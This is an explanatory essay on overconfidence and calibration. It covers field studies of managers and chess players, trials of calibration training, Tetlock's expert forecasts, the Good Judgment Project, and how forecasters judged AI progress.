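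METR thought AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the increase (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*). In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) objects to posts claiming that the new trial found an 18% boost to productivity, because METR did not draw that conclusion.

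An outside analyst found a sign that the developers could judge which tasks suited AI. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated that AI made work 6% faster across the whole sample and 12% faster on tasks that developers had predicted would be much shorter with AI. The estimates come from the same unreliable data, but they show how a person can misjudge a tool's average effect and still be somewhat able to tell good uses from bad ones.

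METR later asked technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work. They estimated that AI had multiplied that value by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected it to reach 2.5 by March 2027 (Mercury, 2026). METR warned that such answers are "not necessarily grounded in reality", partly because the developers in its first trial had overestimated the effect of AI on their time by about 40 percentage points. ClawdBytes' *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early 2026 AI on Tech Worker Productivity* (2026) reports that seven respondents claimed AI had made their work at least ten times more valuable. METR could examine the public work of two of them, and both seemed to have exaggerated substantially.

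The workers may be right that the tools have improved a great deal, but feeling faster is weak evidence about the size of the gain. A developer who mistakenly felt faster in 2025 could have had much the same experience in 2026, even if the tools really were speeding up their work by then.

### What researchers cannot see from outside

People in field studies may know things that the researchers do not. A store manager might expect a better quarter because a new office block is about to open across the street, and company records of her past rankings would not show this. Huffman and colleagues allowed for this by adding private information to their model in whatever form best fitted the managers' predictions. The model still fitted poorly, and the private information had to take an implausible form.

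Private knowledge is a poor explanation for these predictions because only a fifth of managers can finish in the top fifth. A manager who has usually finished near the bottom needs strong private evidence before she should expect to finish near the top. If many managers had such evidence, much of it would have to be wrong, and sensible managers would learn to trust it less. A few managers could rationally be far more hopeful than their records suggest, or many could be slightly more hopeful. It is much harder to explain why nearly half predicted a higher fifth than their records supported. However, the test would have been stricter if the researchers had asked each manager for her chance of finishing in each fifth, rather than only for her most likely result.

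People may also express confidence to make a good impression. A patient may prefer a doctor who sounds certain, and a manager may want her boss to think she is ambitious. The chess survey was anonymous, and Huffman and colleagues promised managers that the company would never see their answers and paid them for accuracy. Park and Santos-Pinto (2010) also paid for accuracy in *Overconfidence in Tournaments*. They asked people entering two poker tournaments and a chess tournament what share of the other players they would beat. At the chess tournament in Sintra, Portugal, a forecast within one percentage point of the truth earned €10, and one off by four points or more earned nothing.

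Poker players still overestimated their position by 7 to 10 percentage points on average, and chess players by 6 or 7. The organisers at Sintra had posted everyone's rating at the entrance, and the chess players would have made better forecasts if they had taken more account of the competition. Showing off is unlikely to explain the whole error, because the reward for accuracy gave players no reason to boast. But the reward was small, and few people could have predicted their place closely enough to win it, so it might not have stopped someone determined to boast.

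The hardest problem with these studies is that people choose which activities to start and which to quit. Suppose that 100 new chess players are equally good. Half of them overestimate their strength by 100 rating points and half underestimate it by 100, so on average they are unbiased. Ten years later, 40 of the optimists are still playing but only 20 of the pessimists are. Those who remain overestimate themselves by 33 points on average, even if nobody has changed their mind.

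If overconfident chess players are less likely to quit, a survey of experienced players would find them overconfident on average, even if beginners as a whole were not and playing chess made no one overconfident. This could explain why experienced people's errors lean towards optimism, but not why ten years of accurate ratings failed to correct them. Huffman and colleagues looked for the same process in the company they studied, where about 6% of managers left each quarter. Overconfident managers seemed slightly less likely to leave, but the difference could have been due to chance. To test for this process in chess, researchers would have to follow players from their first tournament and keep asking them how good they think they are, even after they quit.

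## Trials of calibration training

Chess players and store managers can look up how well they have done, but nobody shows them how often they are right when they feel 90% sure. Calibration training provides this feedback. Trainees answer many questions, state how sure they are of each answer, and then compare their confidence with their hit rate. In most trials this made people less confident, which helps anyone who is overconfident. There is much less evidence that trainees learn to tell which of their answers are more likely to be right.

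### What trainees do

The consultancy Hubbard Decision Research sells a three-to-four-hour online course called Calibrated Probability Assessments. According to Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, trainees take six general knowledge tests. The tests mix true-or-false statements with questions, such as when Shakespeare was born, that trainees answer by giving a range they are 90% sure contains the answer.

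After each test, trainees receive two kinds of feedback. Outcome feedback gives them the right answers, so a trainee who got 14 out of 20 can see which six she missed. Performance feedback shows how her confidence compared with the share of questions she got right. If her average confidence was 85%, she expected to get 17 right and was overconfident by three answers.

The course also teaches the equivalent-bet test, which helps people put a number on how sure they feel. Suppose a trainee is 90% sure that Toronto has between 4 and 7 million people. If she thinks the true figure is as likely to fall below her range as above it, she should be 95% sure that it is above 4 million. She imagines two games with a prize of $1,000. In the first, she wins if Toronto has more than 4 million people. In the second, she spins a wheel that gives her a 95% chance of winning. If she would rather spin the wheel,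 she is less than 95% sure and should reduce her lower limit. At 3 million she might prefer to bet on Toronto, and at 3.5 million she might have no preference, so she sets her lower limit at 3.5 million. She then tests her upper limit the same way. On a true-or-false question, she adjusts the percentage instead.

The test helps a person state her confidence accurately, but it can't show whether that confidence is justified. Someone who feels 90% sure of answers that are right 60% of the time will be as willing to bet on them as on a wheel with a 90% chance of winning, and she can discover her mistake only through feedback.

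The trainee next does a premortem, a technique Gary Klein devised for testing plans. It is a way of considering the opposite, in which she assumes that her answer is wrong, thinks of reasons why, and adjusts it. She might realise that she knows little about Toronto and widen her range again. Then she takes another test and repeats the process.

### The first trials

In *Training for calibration* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions each. After every session, a researcher spent five to ten minutes going over each person's calibration curve and scores with them. Calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions had similar results. About a third of the participants seemed to use probabilities well on some tasks before any training.

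People who learn nearly everything from one round of feedback may have learned something quite simple, such as that they are usually too sure. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, looked more closely at what feedback teaches. They showed 84 students 100 slides of artworks and asked how likely each work was to come from the later of two periods, such as the Renaissance rather than the Middle Ages. Half the slides were hard and half were easy. The researchers then divided the students at random into three groups. One group received performance feedback, with a few minutes of personal advice, another heard a 30-minute lecture on art history, and the third had no training. Everyone then judged another 100 slides. These are the results before and after training, with overconfidence in percentage points:

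| | Overconfidence, hard slides | Overconfidence, easy slides | Share right, hard slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance feedback | 18.8 → 10.6 | 4.2 → −2.2 | 56% → 58% |
| Art history lecture | 17.6 → 18.4 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 57% → 71% |
| No training | 18.8 → 16.8 | 4.9 → 2.3 | 58% → 60% |

Performance feedback reduced overconfidence on the hard slides by about six points more than no training did, a barely statistically significant difference. It left students slightly underconfident on the easy slides and did not improve their discrimination. The lecture improved discrimination on the hard slides but made students more overconfident on the easy ones. Stone and Opel suspected that the lecturer had presented the features of each period too much like firm rules, leading students to think they had learned more than they had.

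The students who received performance feedback became less overconfident mainly by avoiding probabilities near 0% and 100%, as the researchers had advised. Most of their answers were between 30% and 70%. Their Brier score on the hard slides improved from 0.293 to 0.259, while the lecture group's improved from 0.287 to 0.233. Only the lecture group clearly improved more than the students without training. People who want to make better judgments may therefore gain at least as much from studying the subject as from calibration training.

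Outcome feedback alone can raise or lower confidence. Stone and Opel describe a 1987 experiment in which Hal Arkes and colleagues gave people five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who were told the answers were slightly underconfident on later questions, while the others were overconfident. Ten years later, Lazar Stankov and John Crawford found that outcome feedback on a vocabulary test made people more overconfident, presumably because they thought they were doing better than they were.

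Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023), in *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, tested whether general training helps with real forecasts. Over 11 weeks, 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football. The more challenging of the app's training programmes took less than 30 minutes and modestly reduced students' overconfidence and improved their calibration and Brier scores. The researchers compared students who were similar on measured characteristics, so unmeasured differences, such as how hard each student tried, could have affected the result. They call the study a "proof of concept".

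### A commercial course for intelligence analysts

Kelly and Mandel tested the Hubbard course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The analysts answered 20 two-choice questions and gave 20 ranges about a week before the course, and did so again about two days after it. All the questions were about the populations of large cities, and the researchers had matched the two tests using results from an earlier group.

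The averages that Kelly and Mandel report imply that the analysts' ranges contained the true figure less than half the time before the course and roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the time after it. The target was 90%, so the ranges were still too narrow after the course.

On the two-choice questions, the analysts were underconfident before the course and significantly more so after it. Their accuracy fell from 80% to 76%, a drop that could be due to chance. Lower accuracy alone would have made them less underconfident, so their confidence must have fallen by more than four percentage points.

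Combining the two tasks hides this problem, because caution on one cancelled out overprecision on the other. Average overconfidence fell from 21 points to one, but the average size of the error, regardless of direction, fell only from 33 points to 19.

### Lower confidence or better calibration

Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had made analysts less confident in general, without making them better at judging what they knew. Suppose an analyst gets 60% of hard questions right and 85% of easy ones. This is how her average confidence might change:

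| | Hard questions (60% right) | Easy questions (85% right) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 75% | 80% |
| Afterwards, if she is simply less sure of everything | 62% | 67% |
| Afterwards, if she judges her own knowledge better | 62% | 84% |

A test of only hard questions could not distinguish between the last two rows. If the test also included easy questions, someone who is merely less sure would do worse than before, as the analysts did on the two-choice task.

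Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983) warned in *Categorical Confidence* that people might respond to feedback by mechanically lowering their probabilities, which works only if later questions are as hard as the ones they trained on. They tried a method that gave people no hint about whether to raise or lower their probabilities. In their first experiment, 175 people sorted 50 questions into piles by how sure they were of their answers, then gave each pile a probability. They were still overconfident by 11 to 14 points, about as much as people who had answered in the usual way.

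Trainees in the Hubbard course get many hints that they should be less confident. The instructors tell them that most people are overconfident, and the course's tables show two degrees of overconfidence but only one of underconfidence. A premortem mostly produces reasons for doubt, even when a trainee is already underconfident.

Kelly and Mandel also found that analysts who improved more on one task did not improve more on the other. They take this as a further sign that analysts had not acquired a general skill, but it is weaker evidence than the growing underconfidence. With only 20 questions, a person who is right 80% of the time in the long run will often score nine percentage points too high or too low by luck. This noise could hide a real link between the two improvements.

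The study had no control group of analysts who took both tests but not the course, so it cannot show how much of the change the course caused. Analysts might have widened their ranges on the second test just because they had seen such questions before or knew that researchers were studying their calibration. In Stone and Opel's experiment, students without training became two or three points less overconfident between tests. The analyst study also cannot separate the effects of feedback, equivalent bets and premortems.

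Even if the course only lowers confidence, it could be worth taking. Most people's ranges are too narrow, so general advice to widen them will usually help.

### A two-minute briefing and an automated score

People may be able to get much of the benefit of lower confidence without taking a course. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports a survey of 1,894 military and civilian national security officials from more than 40 countries. The officials estimated the chances that statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time.

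Friedman randomly chose 689 officials to read a briefing before the survey, while 643 others did not see it. The briefing showed an earlier group's calibration curve and explained that almost everyone in that group would have scored better by being less certain. Officials spent about two minutes on it. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others, and Friedman attributes 91% of the improvement to lower certainty.

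This is a real benefit. Someone who gives a 90% chance to statements that are true 57% of the time has a Brier score of 0.354 on them. If she said 70% instead, she would score 0.262 without knowing anything more. But even the officials who read the briefing would have done better, on average, by saying 50% every time, which scores 0.25. Friedman tested them only once, right after they read the briefing, so the effect may not last.

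The survey also does not show that these officials are overconfident in their daily work, when they have more time and information. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked over 1,500 forecasts that a strategic intelligence unit had made over about six years. The analysts' calibration and discrimination were good, and their errors were towards underconfidence, so a warning about overconfidence could have made their forecasts worse.

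Martin and Mandel's *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (2025) tested automated feedback in two controlled experiments, with 610 and 871 people. Participants chose which of two cities they thought was larger and stated their confidence. One group learned after each question whether they were right. Another group also received a score that took their confidence into account, and learned after each block of questions whether they were overconfident or underconfident. The scoring rule came from Greenberg's *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) and was designed to be easy to understand. Neither kind of feedback improved calibration.

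Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees discussed their results with a researcher, which may have helped them more than a score on a screen. People may also have had little overconfidence to correct on the city questions. Still, the two experiments are the largest controlled tests of feedback covered here, and they give good reason to doubt that an app will improve calibration just by scoring people's answers.

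### Whether training transfers and lasts

People take calibration training to make better judgments at work. In the 1980 training experiments, the benefits carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. The analysts in Kelly and Mandel's study trained on general knowledge and gave better ranges for city populations, so the advice to widen ranges can carry over to a new subject. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' football study suggests that training can improve real forecasts somewhat, although the effect was small.

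Few researchers have tested people long after training. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, gave a test of 500 questions to 15 of their former trainees, three to 12 months after the training. (Some trainees had already answered all 500 during the training and the others had answered a small fraction, but nobody had told them the right answers.) They compared the trainees with 12 untrained people and eight calibration researchers, including themselves:

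| | Untrained people | Former trainees | Calibration researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers right | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Overconfidence, in points | +5.7 | −2.9 | −6.8 |
| Share of answers they called certain | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| Share of "certain" answers that were right | 85% | 96% | 97% |

The former trainees still seemed more cautious than untrained people, but they were no better at adjusting their confidence to the difficulty of the questions. If a person's accuracy is 20 percentage points higher on easy questions than on hard ones, her confidence should be too. The trainees' confidence would typically have been only six points higher, compared with seven for untrained people and 12 for the researchers.

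The trainees had the best calibration scores of the three groups, but Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggest that this may have been luck. The test was about as hard as the training questions, so the confidence the trainees had learned happened to suit it. Also, only 16 of the 24 people who had taken the training agreed to return, so the comparison was not random. All eight researchers were underconfident, probably because they knew how common overconfidence was and tried too hard to avoid it.

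### Training against biases in general

Other courses try to correct biases that lead people to wrong conclusions, such as confirmation bias. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested videos that teach people about these biases and computer games that also give them practice and personal feedback. According to the abstract of *Debiasing Decisions*, the games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later, while the videos reduced it by at least 19% both times. The improvement extended to kinds of problem the training had not covered. This is better evidence of lasting effects than most calibration trials provide, but the study measured bias on test problems, not whether people's confidence matched how often they were right.

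Sellier and colleagues (2019) tested one of the games on business students who did not know that a class exercise was part of the study. The exercise was a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Because their schedules differed, some of the 290 students played the game before the case and others afterwards (*Training to reduce cognitive biases*, 2019). Those who had already played it were 29% less likely to choose the worse option, which fitted their initial hypothesis.

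PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* says that the trained students' better decisions address the worry that such training makes people overcorrect. But the students' case was modelled on the Challenger launch, which should not have gone ahead, so students who had merely become more hesitant would also have done well. To rule this out, researchers would need a second case in which the students' first idea was right and going ahead was the better choice.

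### What practitioners report

People who have practised calibration often recommend it. The forum post *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* says that in a few hours a person can answer hundreds of questions and discover, for instance, that she is right only 65% of the time when she feels 80% sure. She can then say 65% whenever she has that feeling. This correction is sensible if her future questions resemble the practice ones, but it could make her underconfident if they are easier.

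*Takeaways from calibration training* describes one person's practice on about 500 questions. That person is confident about their own experience but unsure how useful it will be to others. This is fair, because people who practise cannot see how their judgments would have changed without it. Another post, *Does “calibrated probability assessment” training work?*, asks whether practice on trivia helps people forecast more important things. It describes data from Douglas Hubbard, who created the Hubbard course, including a report that technology executives predicted more accurately after training. These records are useful, but they come from the seller of the training, and executives who choose to take a course may differ from those who don't.

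The practitioners are probably right that many people discover they are overconfident and become more cautious. The randomised experiments by Stone and Opel and by Friedman support this. But Martin and Mandel found that feedback does not always have this effect. No trial described here shows convincingly that calibration training makes people better at telling their good judgments from their bad ones.

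### What to measure before and after a course

An organisation should first measure whether its staff are overconfident or underconfident. It can ask them to attach probabilities to forecasts they already make at work and set a date for checking each one. If they are underconfident, as the strategic intelligence analysts were, a course that mainly lowers confidence is the wrong remedy.

The tests before and after the course should include both hard and easy questions, with some asking for a range and others for a yes-or-no judgment. The organisation should report results for each type separately, so that overconfidence on one cannot cancel out underconfidence on another. It should also compare people's average confidence in their right answers with their average confidence in their wrong ones. If both fall by ten points, people have become more cautious, but if only their confidence in wrong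 answers falls, they have become better at recognising their mistakes.

Twenty questions are enough to show a change in a large group but not in one person. Luck typically moves a person's score by about nine points over 20 questions and about three points over 200. A person who practises alone should record a few hundred judgments before drawing conclusions about herself. She doesn't need a control group if she only wants to know whether she has improved, not why.

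An organisation that is paying for a calibration course needs a control group to tell whether the course works. It can randomly choose half of its staff to take the course first, and test everyone before and after. About six months later, it should test everyone again, using new questions and the forecasts they have made at work in the meantime, and then train the other half.

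## Forecasting tournaments and track records

Suppose a manager writes on 1 March that a client has an 80% chance of renewing its contract by 30 June. The written record prevents her from later misremembering the forecast as 50%. Because the forecast has a deadline, she knows when to check it, even if nothing dramatic happens. The wording also defines in advance what counts as a renewal, which makes it harder to interpret an unclear outcome in her own favour. After 100 such forecasts, she can compare her confidence with her hit rate, using a list that includes her failures as well as her successes.

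Most opinions are too vague to be checked against events. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) complains that people will say AI can never reason but won't say it will never beat a human at Go, because events could refute the second claim. He adds that when a field changes quickly, people struggle to remember what they thought was impossible a few years earlier.

### Tetlock's political experts

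The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from experts for almost 20 years and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. A review of his later book, *Superforecasting*, gives the total as 82,361 predictions by 284 people in fields such as political science, economics and journalism. For each question, experts rated the likelihood of three outcomes on a scale from 0 to 10. The outcomes could be that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, as Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*.

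When experts called an event impossible or nearly impossible, it happened 15% of the time, according to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019). More than a quarter of the events they called certain did not happen. Neither years of experience nor access to classified information made a difference.

In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) put the experts' average overconfidence at 12 percentage points. It was over 20 points for long-range forecasts in an expert's own field, and about three points for short-range forecasts outside it. Because these forecasts differed in both time span and expertise, the two figures cannot show how much each contributed. But people forecasting outside their field were no less accurate than the specialists.

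Part of the trouble was that experts forgot to allow for being wrong about how the world works. Take an economist who is 70% sure of her theory. If it is right, there is a 90% chance of a recession, and if it is wrong, the chance is 30%. Her forecast should be

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 30% = 72%

In another post, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins reports that the experts almost always calculated the odds as if their own view were correct. On that basis, this economist would have said 90%.

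Many experts also remembered giving higher odds to what happened than they actually had. Others excused badly wrong forecasts by saying they had almost been right. Tetlock could detect both errors only because he had the experts' original probability estimates.

A numerical forecast is useful even for a single event. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, in *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that before the 2016 American election, the best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning and the most overconfident gave her 95% or 98%. Her defeat does not prove that 70% was too high, but a 70% forecast implied a 30% chance of that result, 15 times the 2% implied by a 98% forecast.

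### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's experts had no training in using probabilities, no reward for accuracy and little prompt feedback. He and his colleagues had a chance to supply all three when IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began a forecasting tournament in 2011. Five university teams competed to submit the most accurate daily probabilities for world events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, did so much better than the other four that the agency stopped funding them after two years.

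IARPA wrote the questions, which had to matter to American policy and have a clear answer, usually within a year. They also had to be hard, so the agency tried to avoid events with less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance of happening. One question was whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. Another was whether Cardinal Peter Turkson would be the next pope.

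Some questions were conditional. For example, forecasters estimated the chance of a North Korean nuclear test if a UN committee added names to its sanctions list, and the chance if it did not. The researchers could score only the estimate whose condition was met, just as an employer sees the work of only the applicants it hires.

Forecasters had to give every possible outcome a probability, and the probabilities had to add up to 100%. They could change their forecasts whenever they liked, and the project calculated a Brier score, where lower is better, for each day the question was open. Suppose a question about whether a president will resign is open for 100 days, and he does resign. A forecaster who says 40% for the first 50 days and 90% for the rest scores an average of 0.185. If she waits until the last ten days to raise her forecast to 90%, she scores 0.325. (The project used Brier's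 original scale, which doubles both figures.) The method therefore rewards people who change their minds as soon as they have good reason to.

The researchers randomly chose who would receive an hour of online training and who would work in a team. Teams had about 15 members, who never had to meet. They shared information on a website, explained their forecasts and criticised one another's, but did not have to agree.

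After the first year, the project put roughly the most accurate 2% of its forecasters in teams together and called them superforecasters. They largely kept their lead in later years instead of regressing to the mean, so luck can't explain most of it, although having such good teammates probably helped. According to the publisher of Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting*, the superforecasters outperformed professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data.

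### What the training taught

The training began with the outside view, which means asking how often something like the event has happened in similar cases before thinking about what is special about this one. Imagine a question about whether a president who faces mass protests will lose power within three months. A forecaster finds 40 similar leaders, of whom six fell within a year, or 15%. If the risk was spread evenly over the year, the chance for three months is

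1 − 0.85^(1/4) = 4%

A forecaster might start from a base rate of 4% for similar leaders, while someone who has spent the morning watching crowds on the news may well start much higher. The forecaster can still raise her estimate if she learns that the army has changed sides. She also has to decide which leaders count as similar, and people who choose different groups will get different base rates.

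Forecasters also learned to average opinions. If one person gives an event a 60% chance and another gives it 90%, their average is 75%. If the event happens, their individual Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.01, a mean of 0.085, while the averaged forecast gets a better (lower) score of 0.0625. The averaged forecast cannot score worse than the mean of the individual scores, whether or not the event happens, because the Brier score gives large errors disproportionate weight.

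The other lessons covered simple statistical models and common biases. Forecasters took a short quiz that compared their confidence with their accuracy. The course warned them against too much caution as well as overconfidence, whereas the commercial course that Kelly and Mandel tested mainly gave people reasons to be less sure.

In the tournament's fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used in explaining a forecast. Those who ticked the box for comparison classes and base rates tended to be more accurate, but those who ticked the one for lessons from political science did not. People chose which boxes to tick, so perhaps better forecasters just liked base rates more. Forecasters who reviewed their past mistakes had worse scores, presumably because people write such reviews after a bad forecast.

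### What training and teamwork changed

In each of the four years, trained people working alone had Brier scores 6% to 12% better than those of untrained people working alone. The comparison included only people who tried more than 30 questions that year. If training affected who kept forecasting, the two groups may have become less comparable, but the advantage was similar every year.

Moore and colleagues examined calibration over the first three years, using 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people. They took the outcome that each forecaster thought most likely and compared her confidence in it with how often such outcomes happened:

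| | Average confidence | Hit rate | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| In a team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| In a team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

On average, people were 65.4% sure and were right 63.3% of the time, a gap of 2.1 points (the paper's abstract gives it as 3%). Both trained groups were significantly less overconfident than untrained people who worked alone. Untrained teams did not clearly differ in overconfidence from any other group.

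Nearly two-thirds of the effect of training came from lower confidence, and the rest came from a higher share of correct forecasts. Teamwork raised people's confidence slightly, but it raised their share of correct forecasts by more.

Lower average confidence explains very little of the improvement in Brier scores. Reducing overconfidence from 4.3 points to 2.0 improves a score by about 0.0014 (0.043² − 0.020²). If an untrained forecaster scores 0.20, a 10% improvement is 0.02, about 14 times as much. Trained forecasters must have gained the rest in other ways, and the researchers found that their discrimination had also improved. Trials of ordinary calibration training have not convincingly shown an improvement in discrimination. The likely reason for the difference is that the project taught people how to make forecasts as well as how confident to be in them.

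The benefit lasted for the whole forecasting year, about nine months, which is longer than the follow-up period in most training studies. Forecasters kept receiving scores during that time, which may have helped them remember what they had learned.

People remained overconfident when they claimed to be certain. Forecasts of 100% made up 7.8% of the total and came true 84% of the time, while forecasts of 95% came true 90% of the time. Claims of certainty were least reliable when people made them soon after a question opened.

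The public rankings may have tempted some people to exaggerate their confidence. If two people both know that an event has an 80% chance, and one says 80% while the other says 100%, the second will get the better score four times out of five. Over 100 such questions, she will stay ahead only if fewer than ten of the events fail to happen. She should expect about 20 failures, so exaggerating is a poor way to win a tournament.

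Tournament forecasters became both more confident and more accurate as a question's closing date approached. In Oskamp's experiment, by contrast, people who read more about Joseph Kidd became much surer but hardly more accurate. The tournament forecasters were following events as they unfolded, and even the passing of time was informative. For example, if the question is whether a president will lose office within three months and he is still there after two, the chance that he will go before the deadline has usually fallen.

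Forecasters also rated their own expertise on each question, and these ratings had little relation to accuracy. In the second year, they rated it by placing themselves in one of five equal groups, relative to the others forecasting on that question. An unbiased group would average 3 on this five-point scale, but the forecasters averaged 2.44. They were slightly too sure of their forecasts, yet they underestimated how their knowledge compared with that of others, as Moore and Healy's theory predicts for a hard task.

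### How far the result extends

The project's volunteers were unusual. About 63% had a master's degree or a doctorate, and 83% were men. Most spent several hours a week on their forecasts, for $150 to $250 a year. Moore and colleagues doubt that age and education explain the good calibration, because both were weak predictors of performance within the group. But everyone in the group had volunteered to make forecasts that would be scored, and the study did not compare them with people who would never volunteer.

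Forecasters could also choose which questions to answer, whereas a doctor or manager cannot skip most decisions. Anyone who skipped a question got the median score of the others in her group or team, so it made sense to answer only when she expected to beat that score. On average, people answered 65 of the 344 questions.

The questions were also short-range, staying open for 114 days on average. Much of the difference between this overconfidence of two points and the 12 points among Tetlock's earlier experts could come from the type of question, because the 12-point average included long-range forecasts. On short-range questions outside their own field, his earlier forecasters were overconfident by only about three points.

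Moore and colleagues could not explain why even untrained people working alone were so well calibrated. If feedback had taught them, they should have improved with experience, but people in their third year were no better calibrated than newcomers. Knowing from the start that someone would score their forecasts may have made them careful. Having to give a probability to every outcome may also have helped by making them think about outcomes they did not expect.

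### Superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament

A person with an excellent record on elections and treaties may be no better than anyone else at predicting technology. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested this between June and October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another.

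By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts in the relevant field had almost the same accuracy. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, which were to assume that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. (AI forecasting systems are stronger opponents than these rules. By summer 2026 the ten best were statistically level with ten professional forecasters, as Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.)

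Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. These are the probabilities they gave to results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

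Unlikely things do happen, so it matters how many separate surprises these were. Someone who thought the four results were unrelated would have put the chance of all four at about one in 32,000 on the superforecasters' views and one in 500 on the experts'. But the results were closely related, because the same advances in AI lay behind them. If any system able to win a gold medal was sure to do the rest as well, then both groups made one large mistake rather than four, and the chance of all four was the chance of the medal, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts.

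Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both climate technology and AI, which made their forecasts better on climate technology and worse on AI. This may be one reason the two groups were similarly accurate overall.

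The correlations between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, so the tournament's organisers could not use accuracy, as they had hoped, to decide whose views on human extinction to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute could score only questions that had resolved within three years, and many of these were about slow trends or rare events. Accuracy on them may be weak evidence of who understands the next 80 years.

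### Later forecasts of AI progress

Another group did much better on AI. Around the end of 2024, 421 people, recruited mostly through the social network X and a newsletter about AI, forecast where several measures would stand a year later. Epoch AI, a research group, compared their median forecasts with the results:

| | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
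| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

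The forecasters were close on most of the tests but much too low on revenue. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. But many also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold. Even from the correct starting figure, tripling would have taken it only to $19.2 billion.

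The forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models posed. Their median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for models acting on their own. All three ratings rose. The median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about what answering 50% each time would score, but three related questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill.

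Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked back over 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. Experts had underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one in September 2026, with a computer-checked proof.

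Todd also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher figure than most people on the same forecasting panel gave. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off". Of his five formal forecasts that could be judged, three fell within his ranges, and in the other two he predicted much slower progress than occurred.

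He gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was sensible when he didn't know which trend would last, but the faster one continued. He also failed to see that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% on a test is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. If he had remembered only that he was more optimistic than most people, he might have concluded that he was right.

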